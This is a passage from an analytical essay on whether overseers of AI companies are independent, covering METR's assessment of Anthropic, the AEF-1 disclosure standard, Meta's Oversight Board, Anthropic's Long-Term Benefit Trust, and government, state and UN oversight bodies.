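Bak-Coleman is also right that section 2.2 covers control by the provider, not by its competitors. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching the section. His example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, but an investment is not the same as control, and he acknowledges that the announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control. He also notes that Goodfire would have to disclose the stake under AEF-1 if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their clinical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

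His hypothetical example of a personal tie is a founder who gives his shares to his sister, sets up an evaluation organisation and then assesses the company where she still works. He says no specific item on the checklist would cover this. The general duty probably would if the evaluator was honest, since almost anyone would regard the sister's shares as a relevant conflict, but the example shows how much the standard relies on good faith. He also says donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 does not cover these donors, because owning shares in a provider does not make a donor the provider.

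His remaining criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access, but this applies to any disclosure standard. Every evaluator wants to be invited back, so disclosing this would not help readers tell evaluators apart. Only a rule that took decisions about access away from the developer would remove the incentive to please it.

Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for its length, noting that medical journal editors use a policy of about a page. The comparison is unfair because that policy covers only conflicts of interest, while AEF-1 also covers the conditions of an evaluation. His stronger criticism is that almost all of its 39 references concern AI and that it overlooks the large literature on conflicts of interest. Other professions have already found and closed some of the gaps that remain in AEF-1. But his claim that the guidelines disguise captured evaluations requires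 evidence that evaluators have served the companies' interests, and gaps in a checklist are not evidence of that.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of these problems appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November 2026. METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could make risks grow faster than people can respond.

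METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI itself caused much of the speedup. There was some disagreement within the team. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so a lot of money may have depended on what investors thought of the company.

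Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The safety concern is plausible, but withholding the details would also help Anthropic against its competitors.

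According to Bak-Coleman, METR disclosed for this assessment that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still records "No" for simultaneous employment, which is accurate because job talks are not employment. The question does not cover such talks, and readers learned about the conflict because METR disclosed more than the question required.

To assess a potential conflict of interest, METR staff write down its full details and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less if METR published those details. This is close to the accountants' test and has the same weakness, which is that the organisation applies it to itself.

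How much the job talks should reduce trust in the assessment depends on how serious they were, which parts the evaluator worked on, and whether a colleague without such a tie checked those parts. The loss of trust should be small if the evaluator interviewed a few employees as part of a large team, and much greater if the evaluator decided how to interpret the redacted data. Sceptical readers of an ordinary scientific paper could look at the data and decide whether the job talks had mattered, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence they would need to do that here.

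It is not obvious which finding would have pleased the prospective employer. Faster progress might attract investors but frighten regulators, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A team that wanted only to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that just before the share sale.

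Together with the critical review in May, this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic does not control METR's conclusions, but weaker evidence that METR is free of all influence. In November METR disputed a warning threshold but agreed that the danger was low. A mildly captured evaluator might also criticise the reasoning while accepting the reassuring conclusion. A clearer test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic wanted to redact the reasons.

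## What does Meta's Oversight Board show?

The embedded evaluators' agreements are too recent to show how a company treats an overseer that criticises it year after year. Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record. It has ruled on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts since January 2021, and it now covers Threads too. Meta owns all three platforms and pays for the Board. Like an AI evaluator, the Board has to convince people that it is independent of a company it relies on. Judging posts differs from testing frontier models, although AI plays a growing part in enforcing the rules on posts.

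Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided in 2018 to create the Board. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) describes the Board as a response to a growing belief that nobody should hold so much unaccountable power over speech.

### Who holds the money and who appoints whom

Meta funds the Board members' pay through a trust rather than directly. It set up the trust in the US state of Delaware in October 2019, and the Oversight Board (2025) publishes the trust's agreement, last amended in December 2025. A bank or trust company holds and invests the money Meta gives and, on the trustees' instructions, pays money into a company that the trust owns. That company pays the members and hires the staff. The trust normally has three to six individual trustees, who manage the company together with the Board's co-chairs.

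Meta cannot take back what it has given the trust, though for tax reasons it can swap an asset for another of equal value. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. Meta therefore cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by emptying the trust. But apart from some insurance costs, the agreement does not require Meta to add money. The trustees can recommend more funding, and Meta decides "in its sole and absolute discretion" whether to provide it.

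The rules on appointments come from the trust agreement and from the bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) issued in June 2025:

| Post | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | A committee of members proposes candidates, the members vote, and the trustees appoint | Two-thirds of the other members with the trustees' approval, and only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Co-chair | The co-chairs and members choose one of the members, and the company's managers appoint | The managers alone, or two-thirds of the members with the managers' approval |
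| Trustee | Meta | Most of the trustees at any time; Meta during set periods, or after a formal accusation of serious wrongdoing |
| Trustees' chair | Meta | Meta, with the consent of most of the trustees |

The members have strong protection. They serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and those who have done the work their contracts require automatically get another term if they want it. Meta had more influence at the start, when, under the charter, it picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other members jointly with them (Oversight Board, 2023). Members now make these choices themselves. For example, when Khaled Mansour became a co-chair, his fellow members selected him and the trustees appointed him (Carozza and San Martín, *Oversight Board Leadership Update*).

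Trustees have much less protection. Meta can tell a trustee to resign "with or without cause" during the last six months of any term, and during the first twelve months of any term after the trustee's first. Those later terms last three years, so Meta can dismiss a trustee without giving a reason during half of each one. The published agreement gives the length of the opening period as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because someone changed six to twelve and left the old figure in. If so, an amendment increased the time when Meta can do this from a third of each later term to half. Trustees earn at least $200,000 a year, which gives them a financial reason to want to stay.

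The rule on removing the trustees' chair has also changed. Under Meta's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), the company could remove the chair from that role only for breaking the rules that applied to it. Meta no longer needs a reason, but the other trustees must agree. This protects the chair better if the other trustees are willing to oppose Meta, and worse otherwise.

The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* describes the trust agreement as a structure that "safeguards the Board's independent judgment from Meta". The agreement protects the independence of the members more than that of the trustees, who approve the budget and make the appointments. A company that wanted a milder Board could choose trustees who would keep the budget small, without putting any pressure on the members directly. There is no public evidence that Meta has done this.

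Meta can also veto changes to the charter, which sets out what the Board may review, so the Board cannot widen its own powers without the company's consent. Meta cannot narrow those powers alone, because a change also needs a majority of the trustees and of the members.

### Which decisions bind Meta

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can take a dispute to the Board, and Meta can refer cases too. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear. The Board then reviews whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's rules, its stated values and international human rights law.

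Suppose Meta removes a video of police shooting at protesters. If the Board overturns the removal, Meta has to restore the video unless doing so could break the law. If the Board also recommends that Meta rewrite the rule behind the removal, Meta only has to reply publicly. A public reply is also all Meta owes to the Board's policy advisory opinions, which are longer reports on a whole area of policy.

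In the trust agreement, Meta commits only to "intend to follow" the Board's nominally binding decisions, and Douek points out that they technically bind no one. The Board has also decided only a little over 200 cases, while Meta's systems make millions of decisions about speech every day. Most of the Board's influence therefore has to come from recommendations that Meta is free to reject.

### Counting the recommendations

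In July 2026, two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reported in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that, by the Board's own count, it had made more than 300 recommendations and Meta had adopted roughly 75% of them "either whole or in part". The home page of the Oversight Board (2024), still in use in September 2026, has lower figures: more than 250 recommendations, with 60% "implemented or in progress".

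The two sets of figures use different categories and may cover different periods. "In part" could describe a recommendation that Meta mostly ignored, and "in progress" could describe one that it never finishes. Social Media Today, a trade news site, leaves out these qualifications and reports that Meta "ultimately implemented 75%".

Even a precise count of the recommendations Meta carries out would be a poor measure of the Board's independence, because a Board that recommended only what Meta already planned to do would have a perfect record. The count also gives a small clarification of a rule the same weight as an expensive change to how Meta enforces it. Douek objects that the Board tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations but not whether users are better off as a result.

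### The retreat from fact-checking

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He said the company's earlier approach had led to "too much censorship". Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users propose notes that add context to posts. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, Zuckerberg reportedly consulted only a handful of people at Meta. He did not consult the Board, and one of its co-chairs later said the changes had come as a surprise.

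The Board's first response was mild. It said it would engage with Meta over Community Notes, and later that it was reviewing the other changes. In February, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, whose more than 250 members include fact-checkers and human rights groups, urged everyone on the Board to resign. In its open letter, the coalition accused Meta of hiding its disregard for human rights behind "an oversight board that has no real power".

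In April, the Board sharply criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily", CNA reports. It later studied Meta's plan to extend Community Notes to other countries. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*, the Board found the system slow, thinly staffed and open to manipulation, and advised Meta not to introduce it in certain countries.

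These criticisms are good evidence of actual independence, because the Board was attacking a policy that Zuckerberg himself had announced while relying on his company for future funding. The three months before the April criticism are harder to interpret. The members may have feared offending Meta, or they may have been working at the normal speed of a body that hears cases and gathers evidence before giving a view.

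The episode reveals more about the Board's power. Meta can ask for the Board's opinion before changing a policy, but it did not ask before making what the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of longtime critics, called the biggest change to content moderation since the Board began. Members can judge each post fairly and still have to apply rules they think are harmful. People who assumed the Board existed to prevent such changes must have thought it was useless, and could easily have mistaken its weakness for loyalty to Meta. The coalition, however, wanted the members to resign because it thought their presence gave false assurance that Meta was accountable, which could be true even if every member was independent.

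### Thirteen million dollars

Meta promised in 2024 to give the Board at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering ending its support. According to Social Media Today, Meta's priorities had changed and it was asking whether it needed an oversight process at all. On 28 May, the Board announced that Meta would provide another $13 million, enough to keep it running through 2028. That is less than half of what Meta promised for a single year, so the Board presumably has savings or expects to spend less.

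The trust protected the money already in it, but the Board still depended on Meta for any further funding. There is no public evidence that the Board's criticism led Meta to consider ending the funding, but an outsider could easily suspect that it did. An outsider could also suspect that members become more cautious as the next funding decision approaches. Evaluators who hope a developer will give them access again have a similar incentive to be cautious.

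Meta may have renewed the funding because it accepts criticism as necessary for credible oversight, or because it thinks the criticism does it little harm when it can reject any recommendation it finds too burdensome. The Board has continued to criticise Meta since receiving the money. In September 2026, for example, it published a decision headlined "Meta Must Do More Against Harmful Deepfakes Containing Hate Speech". This is some evidence that the renewal did not silence the Board, but Meta probably minds a demand for better enforcement less than criticism of one of its chief executive's own policies.

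### Legitimacy without hard answers

Before Meta retreated from fact-checking, Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, argued that the Board had succeeded where many expected it to fail. Critics had called it "toothless" and a sham, but in her view it had become meaningfully independent of Meta and pushed at the limits of its narrow remit. It had won some reforms that campaigners had sought for years and revealed parts of the moderation system that outsiders had been unable to see.

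The Board also gained what she calls sociological legitimacy, which is close to perceived legitimacy. Newspapers reported its decisions much as they report court judgments. The American Civil Liberties Union, members of the US Congress and London's Metropolitan Police sent it comments on cases. Israel's Supreme Court mentioned it as an example of the due process that Meta offers users. The main legal databases list its decisions alongside judicial opinions.

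Douek complains that the Board won this acceptance while avoiding the hardest part of its job. Human rights law mainly restrains governments, and the Board has not explained how principles of free speech should change when a private company makes the rules. In the most controversial cases, it has often declined to give a final answer. The New York Times ran a column headlined "Facebook's 'Supreme Court' Tells Zuckerberg He's the Decider" after the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in May 2021 but sent the question of how long it should last back to the company.

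This is the "empty promise" in her title. An overseer can gain acceptance by following careful procedures and offending nobody too badly, so its legitimacy is a poor measure of what it achieves. Companies and governments that ask only for "more legitimate" oversight may encourage this behaviour.

Douek's evidence that the Board is accepted comes almost entirely from professionals, such as journalists, academics, campaigners and officials. Some of them had a stake in the cases. The Metropolitan Police, for example, commented on a case about a music video that Instagram had removed at their request. So they clearly thought the Board could affect the outcome, but they may not have thought it impartial. Her case does not draw on a survey of Facebook users. Participants in the content moderation experiment described earlier rated an expert panel highly, but that panel was imaginary. The Board's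 standing with the wider public is therefore uncertain.

Later events support parts of her argument. The calls for resignation in 2025 were a reaction to Meta's conduct, not to any ruling by the Board, which suggests that acceptance of a company's overseer can depend heavily on how the company behaves. But the Board does not always avoid controversy, since its advice on Community Notes took a clear position on a divisive policy. Its April criticism of Meta for acting hastily is a weaker counterexample, because that was a safer position than deciding whether fact-checking should continue.

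Chu, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, disagrees with Douek about the Board's independence. She argues that the Board's many ties to Meta and its limited jurisdiction weaken its legitimacy. She prefers the dispute bodies set up under the European Union's Digital Services Act, because a public authority has to certify them. Chu and Douek disagree partly because Douek gives weight to how the Board has behaved and Chu to how Meta designed it. A body can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as some European regulators did. Chu's point about jurisdiction also concerns power more than independence, since a court that hears only parking cases may still be free to decide them as it sees fit.

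### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the Board compare it with what Meta's users would have without it. A user who lost Meta's own appeal would have to go to court or, in the European Union, to a certified dispute body. If the members had resigned in February 2025, Meta could still have ended its fact-checking programme, and it would no longer have had to respond publicly to the Board's objections. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, argued after the new funding that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, seek advice on policy and respond to recommendations.

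Board members have an obvious interest in defending the institution that pays them, but Douek, one of its most searching critics, agrees that it has led to meaningful reforms. The Board is therefore better than nothing unless it also delays something better. The coalition assumes that it does, by making Meta look as if someone were already holding it to account.

The Board's existence did not stop the European Union from imposing legal duties on Meta through the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The United States has no equivalent law, but American platforms had broad legal immunity for their moderation long before the Board began. It is hard to know whether American legislators would have done more without the Board.

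### What the members want from AI companies

Some of the Board's members now recommend a similar institution for frontier AI. Yoshino and Lemos argue that legislation is necessary but too slow, because companies have moved on by the time legislators have responded to one generation of technology. They urge developers to set up outside bodies that would decide specific questions, such as whether a company had followed its own stated values, and publish their reasons. Such a body would need:

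- funding that the company cannot take back
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company faces new challenges
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both
- standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it has already committed to

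The Board's history shows some gaps in this list. In 2026 Meta could not take back the money it had given, but it could still consider ending its support. A body therefore remains dependent if its funding is irrevocable but runs out every few years. Its members are also not fully protected if the company can dismiss the trustees who appoint them. Yoshino and Lemos want the body to control its own membership, which would reduce this second problem, but somebody would still have to approve the budget.

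This kind of board may also be less suited to AI decisions than to social media posts. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, and both sides can usually see what the dispute is about. Blocking a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the board would need secret technical evidence to judge whether the model was dangerous. A developer would therefore be much less willing than Meta to make such decisions binding. If it accepted a board only for minor disputes, it could still rewrite its safety policy without asking anyone, as Meta did with fact-checking.

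Suzanne Nossel, another member, has criticised the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, a statement of the principles the model should follow. Yoshino and Lemos report that she objects that the constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Nossel draws on her time on the Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The Oversight Board followed on 1 October with an open letter to people who build AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

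The Board has a stake in this advice because it wants AI companies to use its services. In July 2026 it published its first research outside content moderation, a study of how ten AI models respond to requests for political criticism. The Board found that the models were more likely to advise against protest when the government in question restricted speech. One of Meta's models was in the sample, and the Board said that Meta had no role in the work. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

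Working for several companies could make the Board more independent, since no single funder could close it. But while it is looking for new clients, it has a reason to avoid offending them. The AI study is mildly reassuring because it criticised models from developers the Board might want as clients. The members' proposals may also be sound whatever their motives, and most of the proposals would be just as useful to a rival organisation.

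### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and by July 2026 its appointees were a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its mission against profit.

This gives the trust a power that Meta's Oversight Board lacks. Directors normally choose a company's chief executive and approve its most important decisions. A majority of them could in principle stop the release of a model they thought too dangerous, while the Oversight Board can only ask Meta to reconsider a policy. But the trust's influence is indirect, because its appointees have to use their own judgment once they are directors, and they may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. They also work in private,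 so an outsider who learned that Anthropic had released a model would not know whether the directors had questioned the release closely or hardly discussed it.

Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but object that it operates in "near-total opacity". Its trustees serve only one-year terms, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders can override its decisions under powers that are poorly understood. The short terms matter more if managers or investors have a say in renewing them, because trustees then have to seek their approval every year. If the trustees choose their own successors, a one-year term gives Anthropic's managers little power over them.

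The shareholders' power is probably the more serious doubt. If a small group of investors could overrule the trustees, the trust would control the board only while those investors agreed with it. The trust would be much more secure if overruling the trustees took nearly all of the shareholders. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes this threshold more important, because many new shareholders will care more about returns than about the company's mission.

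Meta's trust agreement has serious weaknesses, but outsiders can read it and judge how much it matters that Meta can dismiss trustees without cause. Anthropic's trust may have much better protection against this, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word until it publishes the agreement.

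## Can government and UN bodies be independent and be believed?

A public body can usually oversee a developer without taking its money, so it avoids the main weakness of Meta's Oversight Board. But politicians create public bodies, fund them and choose their leaders, and politicians have their own stakes in AI. A public overseer therefore has to be independent of both industry and government. Even if it accepts nothing from companies, they can influence it through the politicians above it, for example by donating to the party of the minister it answers to. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies, large donations to political parties, and public officials who own shares in companies being regulated.

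### A legal duty to look impartial

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this double problem in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in March 2010. A 1995 directive required data-protection authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany's federal states, the state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised companies' use of personal data, and could influence or replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies, and that government oversight was part of ordinary administration.

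The court disagreed. It held that the mere risk of political influence was enough, even though nobody had shown that a state government had interfered in a case. An authority that expects its superiors to overrule it may adjust its decisions in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". Authorities that guard people's privacy also have to remain "above any suspicion of partiality", so their legal duty includes appearing impartial.

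The judges also explained why a government might not be neutral about a private company. It might be the company's partner or customer, want the company's data for tax or police work, or put the local economy first. A government that oversees AI can have the same motives, for example if it hopes a developer will build a data centre in a poor region.

Germany's best argument was that independence could weaken democratic control. Ministers answer to parliament, so an authority free of ministers' control might seem to answer to nobody whom voters can remove. The court replied that parliament could still define the authority's powers, have a say in who led it and require it to report, and that judges could review its decisions.

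Two later judgments made the duty more specific. In 2012 the court ruled against Austria, whose data-protection authority had its office inside the Federal Chancellery, even though Austrian law freed the authority's members from instructions. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data-protection supervisor's term early. These cases interpret data-protection law, so they don't bind AI overseers in general, but they offer a demanding standard for where an overseer is housed and who can dismiss its leader.

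### The European Union's AI overseers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires most national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but does not require them to be completely independent of government. It is stricter about some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, where the overseer must be a data-protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. A minister may therefore have more room to influence the authority that checks hiring software than the one that checks police software.

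The European Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, and a company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice.

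The AI Office has no comparable protection from the Commission, which also tries to help European AI companies grow and negotiates trade with the United States. Commissioners could delay a case against an American developer to avoid a dispute over tariffs, or go easy on a European developer. This is a problem even if they have done neither. If the AI Office were a data-protection authority, its position inside the Commission would probably be unlawful for much the same reason that Austria's arrangement was.

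A scientific panel of experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to a model that poses a serious risk. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests. These rules strongly protect the panel from industry influence but protect it less from the Commission, which selects the experts and decides what to do with an alert.

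### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models from inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could change its priorities, budget or leadership without a new law. The department is also responsible for attracting AI investment. In February 2025, when the government gave the institute its present name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services.

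None of this shows that a minister has changed a test result. The institute's staff are civil servants with a duty of impartiality, and a government that relies on AI has good reason to want honest tests. But the department has interests in the companies' success and authority over the people who test their models, a problem the judges in *Commission v Germany* would have recognised. The institute also relies on developers for early access, much as METR does. It may be fairly independent in practice, but it has no formal protection from the department or the developers.

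Critics have attacked the institute's staff as well as its position. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) examined the institute's predecessor and alleged that private interests could unduly influence an "elite group" at the centre of British AI policy. The allegation rested on an analysis of the members' backgrounds and concerned what the taskforce might do. People's backgrounds can be a good reason to ask them to declare their interests, but they are weak evidence about decisions those people have yet to make.

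### America's president and his regulators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for the US government. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed and refocused the center, asking it to assess models for national security risks and to help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An accountant would call the second task an advocacy threat. A foreign government reading CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have judged an American model differently.

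The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also has power over developers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) recount in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that a Commerce directive in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and the government imposed and lifted it at its discretion, without a statutory process. A department that can do this is hardly subservient to the industry. But any CAISI report on Anthropic during those days, favorable or not, would have looked like part of the dispute.

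Congress could once shield a regulator from such pressure by making it a commission with several members whom the president could dismiss only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On 29 June 2026 it overruled that case by six votes to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed, lost her challenge.

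Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who can remove them at will. An agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house or suing in federal court. An AI regulator with real authority over developers would do some or all of these things, so the president could probably remove its commissioners at will, even if a statute protected them. On the same day, the court upheld protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would not have.

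The ruling rests on a view of democracy similar to the one Germany defended in Luxembourg, that officials should answer to someone voters elected. Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the majority had upset more than a century of practice. Slaughter had told NPR, as quoted by Texas Standard, that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts". The ruling settles for now what the Constitution allows, but it does not make a commissioner who fears dismissal any more impartial.

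The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Many commissions have a bare majority from the president's party, so a supermajority rule would give the minority a say. If an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to act, those three could not punish a disfavoured developer on their own. But if the president dismissed the other two members and did not replace them, the commission could not approve any decision, which might suit developers.

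### The White House accord

The federal government's newest answer leaves the choice of overseer to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists. The accord is a voluntary commitment to four layers of control:

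- technical and operational controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. So each company will hire its own auditor and help write the criteria the auditor uses to judge it.

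Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord uses the word "independent" without saying what independence requires, who may carry out an assessment or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. In her example, two companies could both keep the promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a narrow test by a firm that helped design the controls, which an accountant would call a self-review threat. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but she is correct about the accord's text.

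Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and, as Gizmodo reported, put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its announced tasks are broader than overseeing the accord and not closely tied to it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that will coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World", consult companies and other groups, and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

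Those tasks don't include checking whether a company's auditor is really independent. If Clayton took that on, he would do so as a presidential appointee. His office uses intelligence about rival countries' AI, and his new job is to keep America ahead. He might be strict with developers, since an unsafe model could threaten national security, but at most he would be independent of industry. The accord also gives him no legal power to make a company change its auditor.

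### State laws that require audits, and state laws that certify auditors

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own officials. Several states have begun to regulate AI auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues compare their laws. The table shows how differently these laws treat independence.

| Law | Must developers have an audit? | Who may do the auditing? |
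|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | No | IVOs must obtain a designation from the state's Government Operations Agency by 2028, by showing expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 (companion bill) | No | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Independent third parties with qualified staff, who examine catastrophic risk |
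| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | No general duty; a pilot programme | Up to five expert-led IVOs that the state selects, which assess systems against state-set risk standards |

Of these laws, only Illinois's requires frontier developers to be audited. California checks the auditor's independence but lets developers decide whether to have an auditor. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry.

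California's approach could still change developers' behaviour if insurers or hospitals insisted on a verdict from a designated IVO, because a developer without one would lose sales. But the state's designation is a judgement about the IVO, and buyers may mistake it for a judgement about the model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and setting that the evaluator examined. Otherwise, a developer could have a designated IVO check one narrow product and let the public assume its whole range had passed.

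Under an audit duty like Illinois's, developers can't choose to go without an audit. The duty does less to prevent leniency if the developer picks the auditor, since the law then guarantees a fee to whichever qualified firm the developer finds most agreeable. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models mainly to reassure the public and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in the same report that organisations often do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Both could be right, since a duty raises the minimum companies do but may also make the more careful ones less willing to let an assessor investigate more deeply.

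State designation also brings back the second half of the double problem. An IVO in California may take nothing from developers and still need approval from a state agency whose head the governor appoints. If the agency could withdraw a designation, it would have some power over an IVO whose findings embarrassed the governor. Kalkar and colleagues note that the designating body could instead be separate from any regulator. That would put it further from politicians, though someone would still have to appoint its members.

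Federal bills would have the same weakness in a stronger form, because the evaluators would depend on the Department of Commerce, which the president controls. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license IVOs to assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs that the department licenses.

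Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful AI companies and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Their report is due in November 2026. Requiring embedded evaluators would take the state beyond certifying auditors.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and reports to governments. It has no power over companies, so its influence depends almost entirely on whether governments believe it. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members.

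This procedure gives governments limited control over the panel. The Secretary-General took their nominations into account, but his list had exactly as many names as there were places, so governments had little room to choose between candidates at the final vote. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN states that nobody in the organisation reviews or approves the panel's findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

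Governments kept other kinds of influence. The panel may examine only non-military uses of AI, so it cannot scrutinize how their armed forces use it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* adds that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's rules of procedure undefined. Its author, Tony Oweke, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he has first-hand knowledge but may favor the member states' side. At the IPCC, all member states together decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Because the AI panel's mandate is vaguer, its members are freer from governments, but outsiders have fewer rules to hold them to.

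The secretariat is a good example. Oweke reports that member states were unwilling to let the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run it and wanted to draw on several UN bodies. The UN says that the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from two other UN agencies, and that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. But the office has its own policy aims, and Tech Policy Press reports that the panel proposed a Global AI Fund which the UN would facilitate. The panel may have proposed the fund on its merits, but outsiders would be more confident of this if the secretariat's staff did not work for an organisation that stood to gain a new role.

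### What its first report left out

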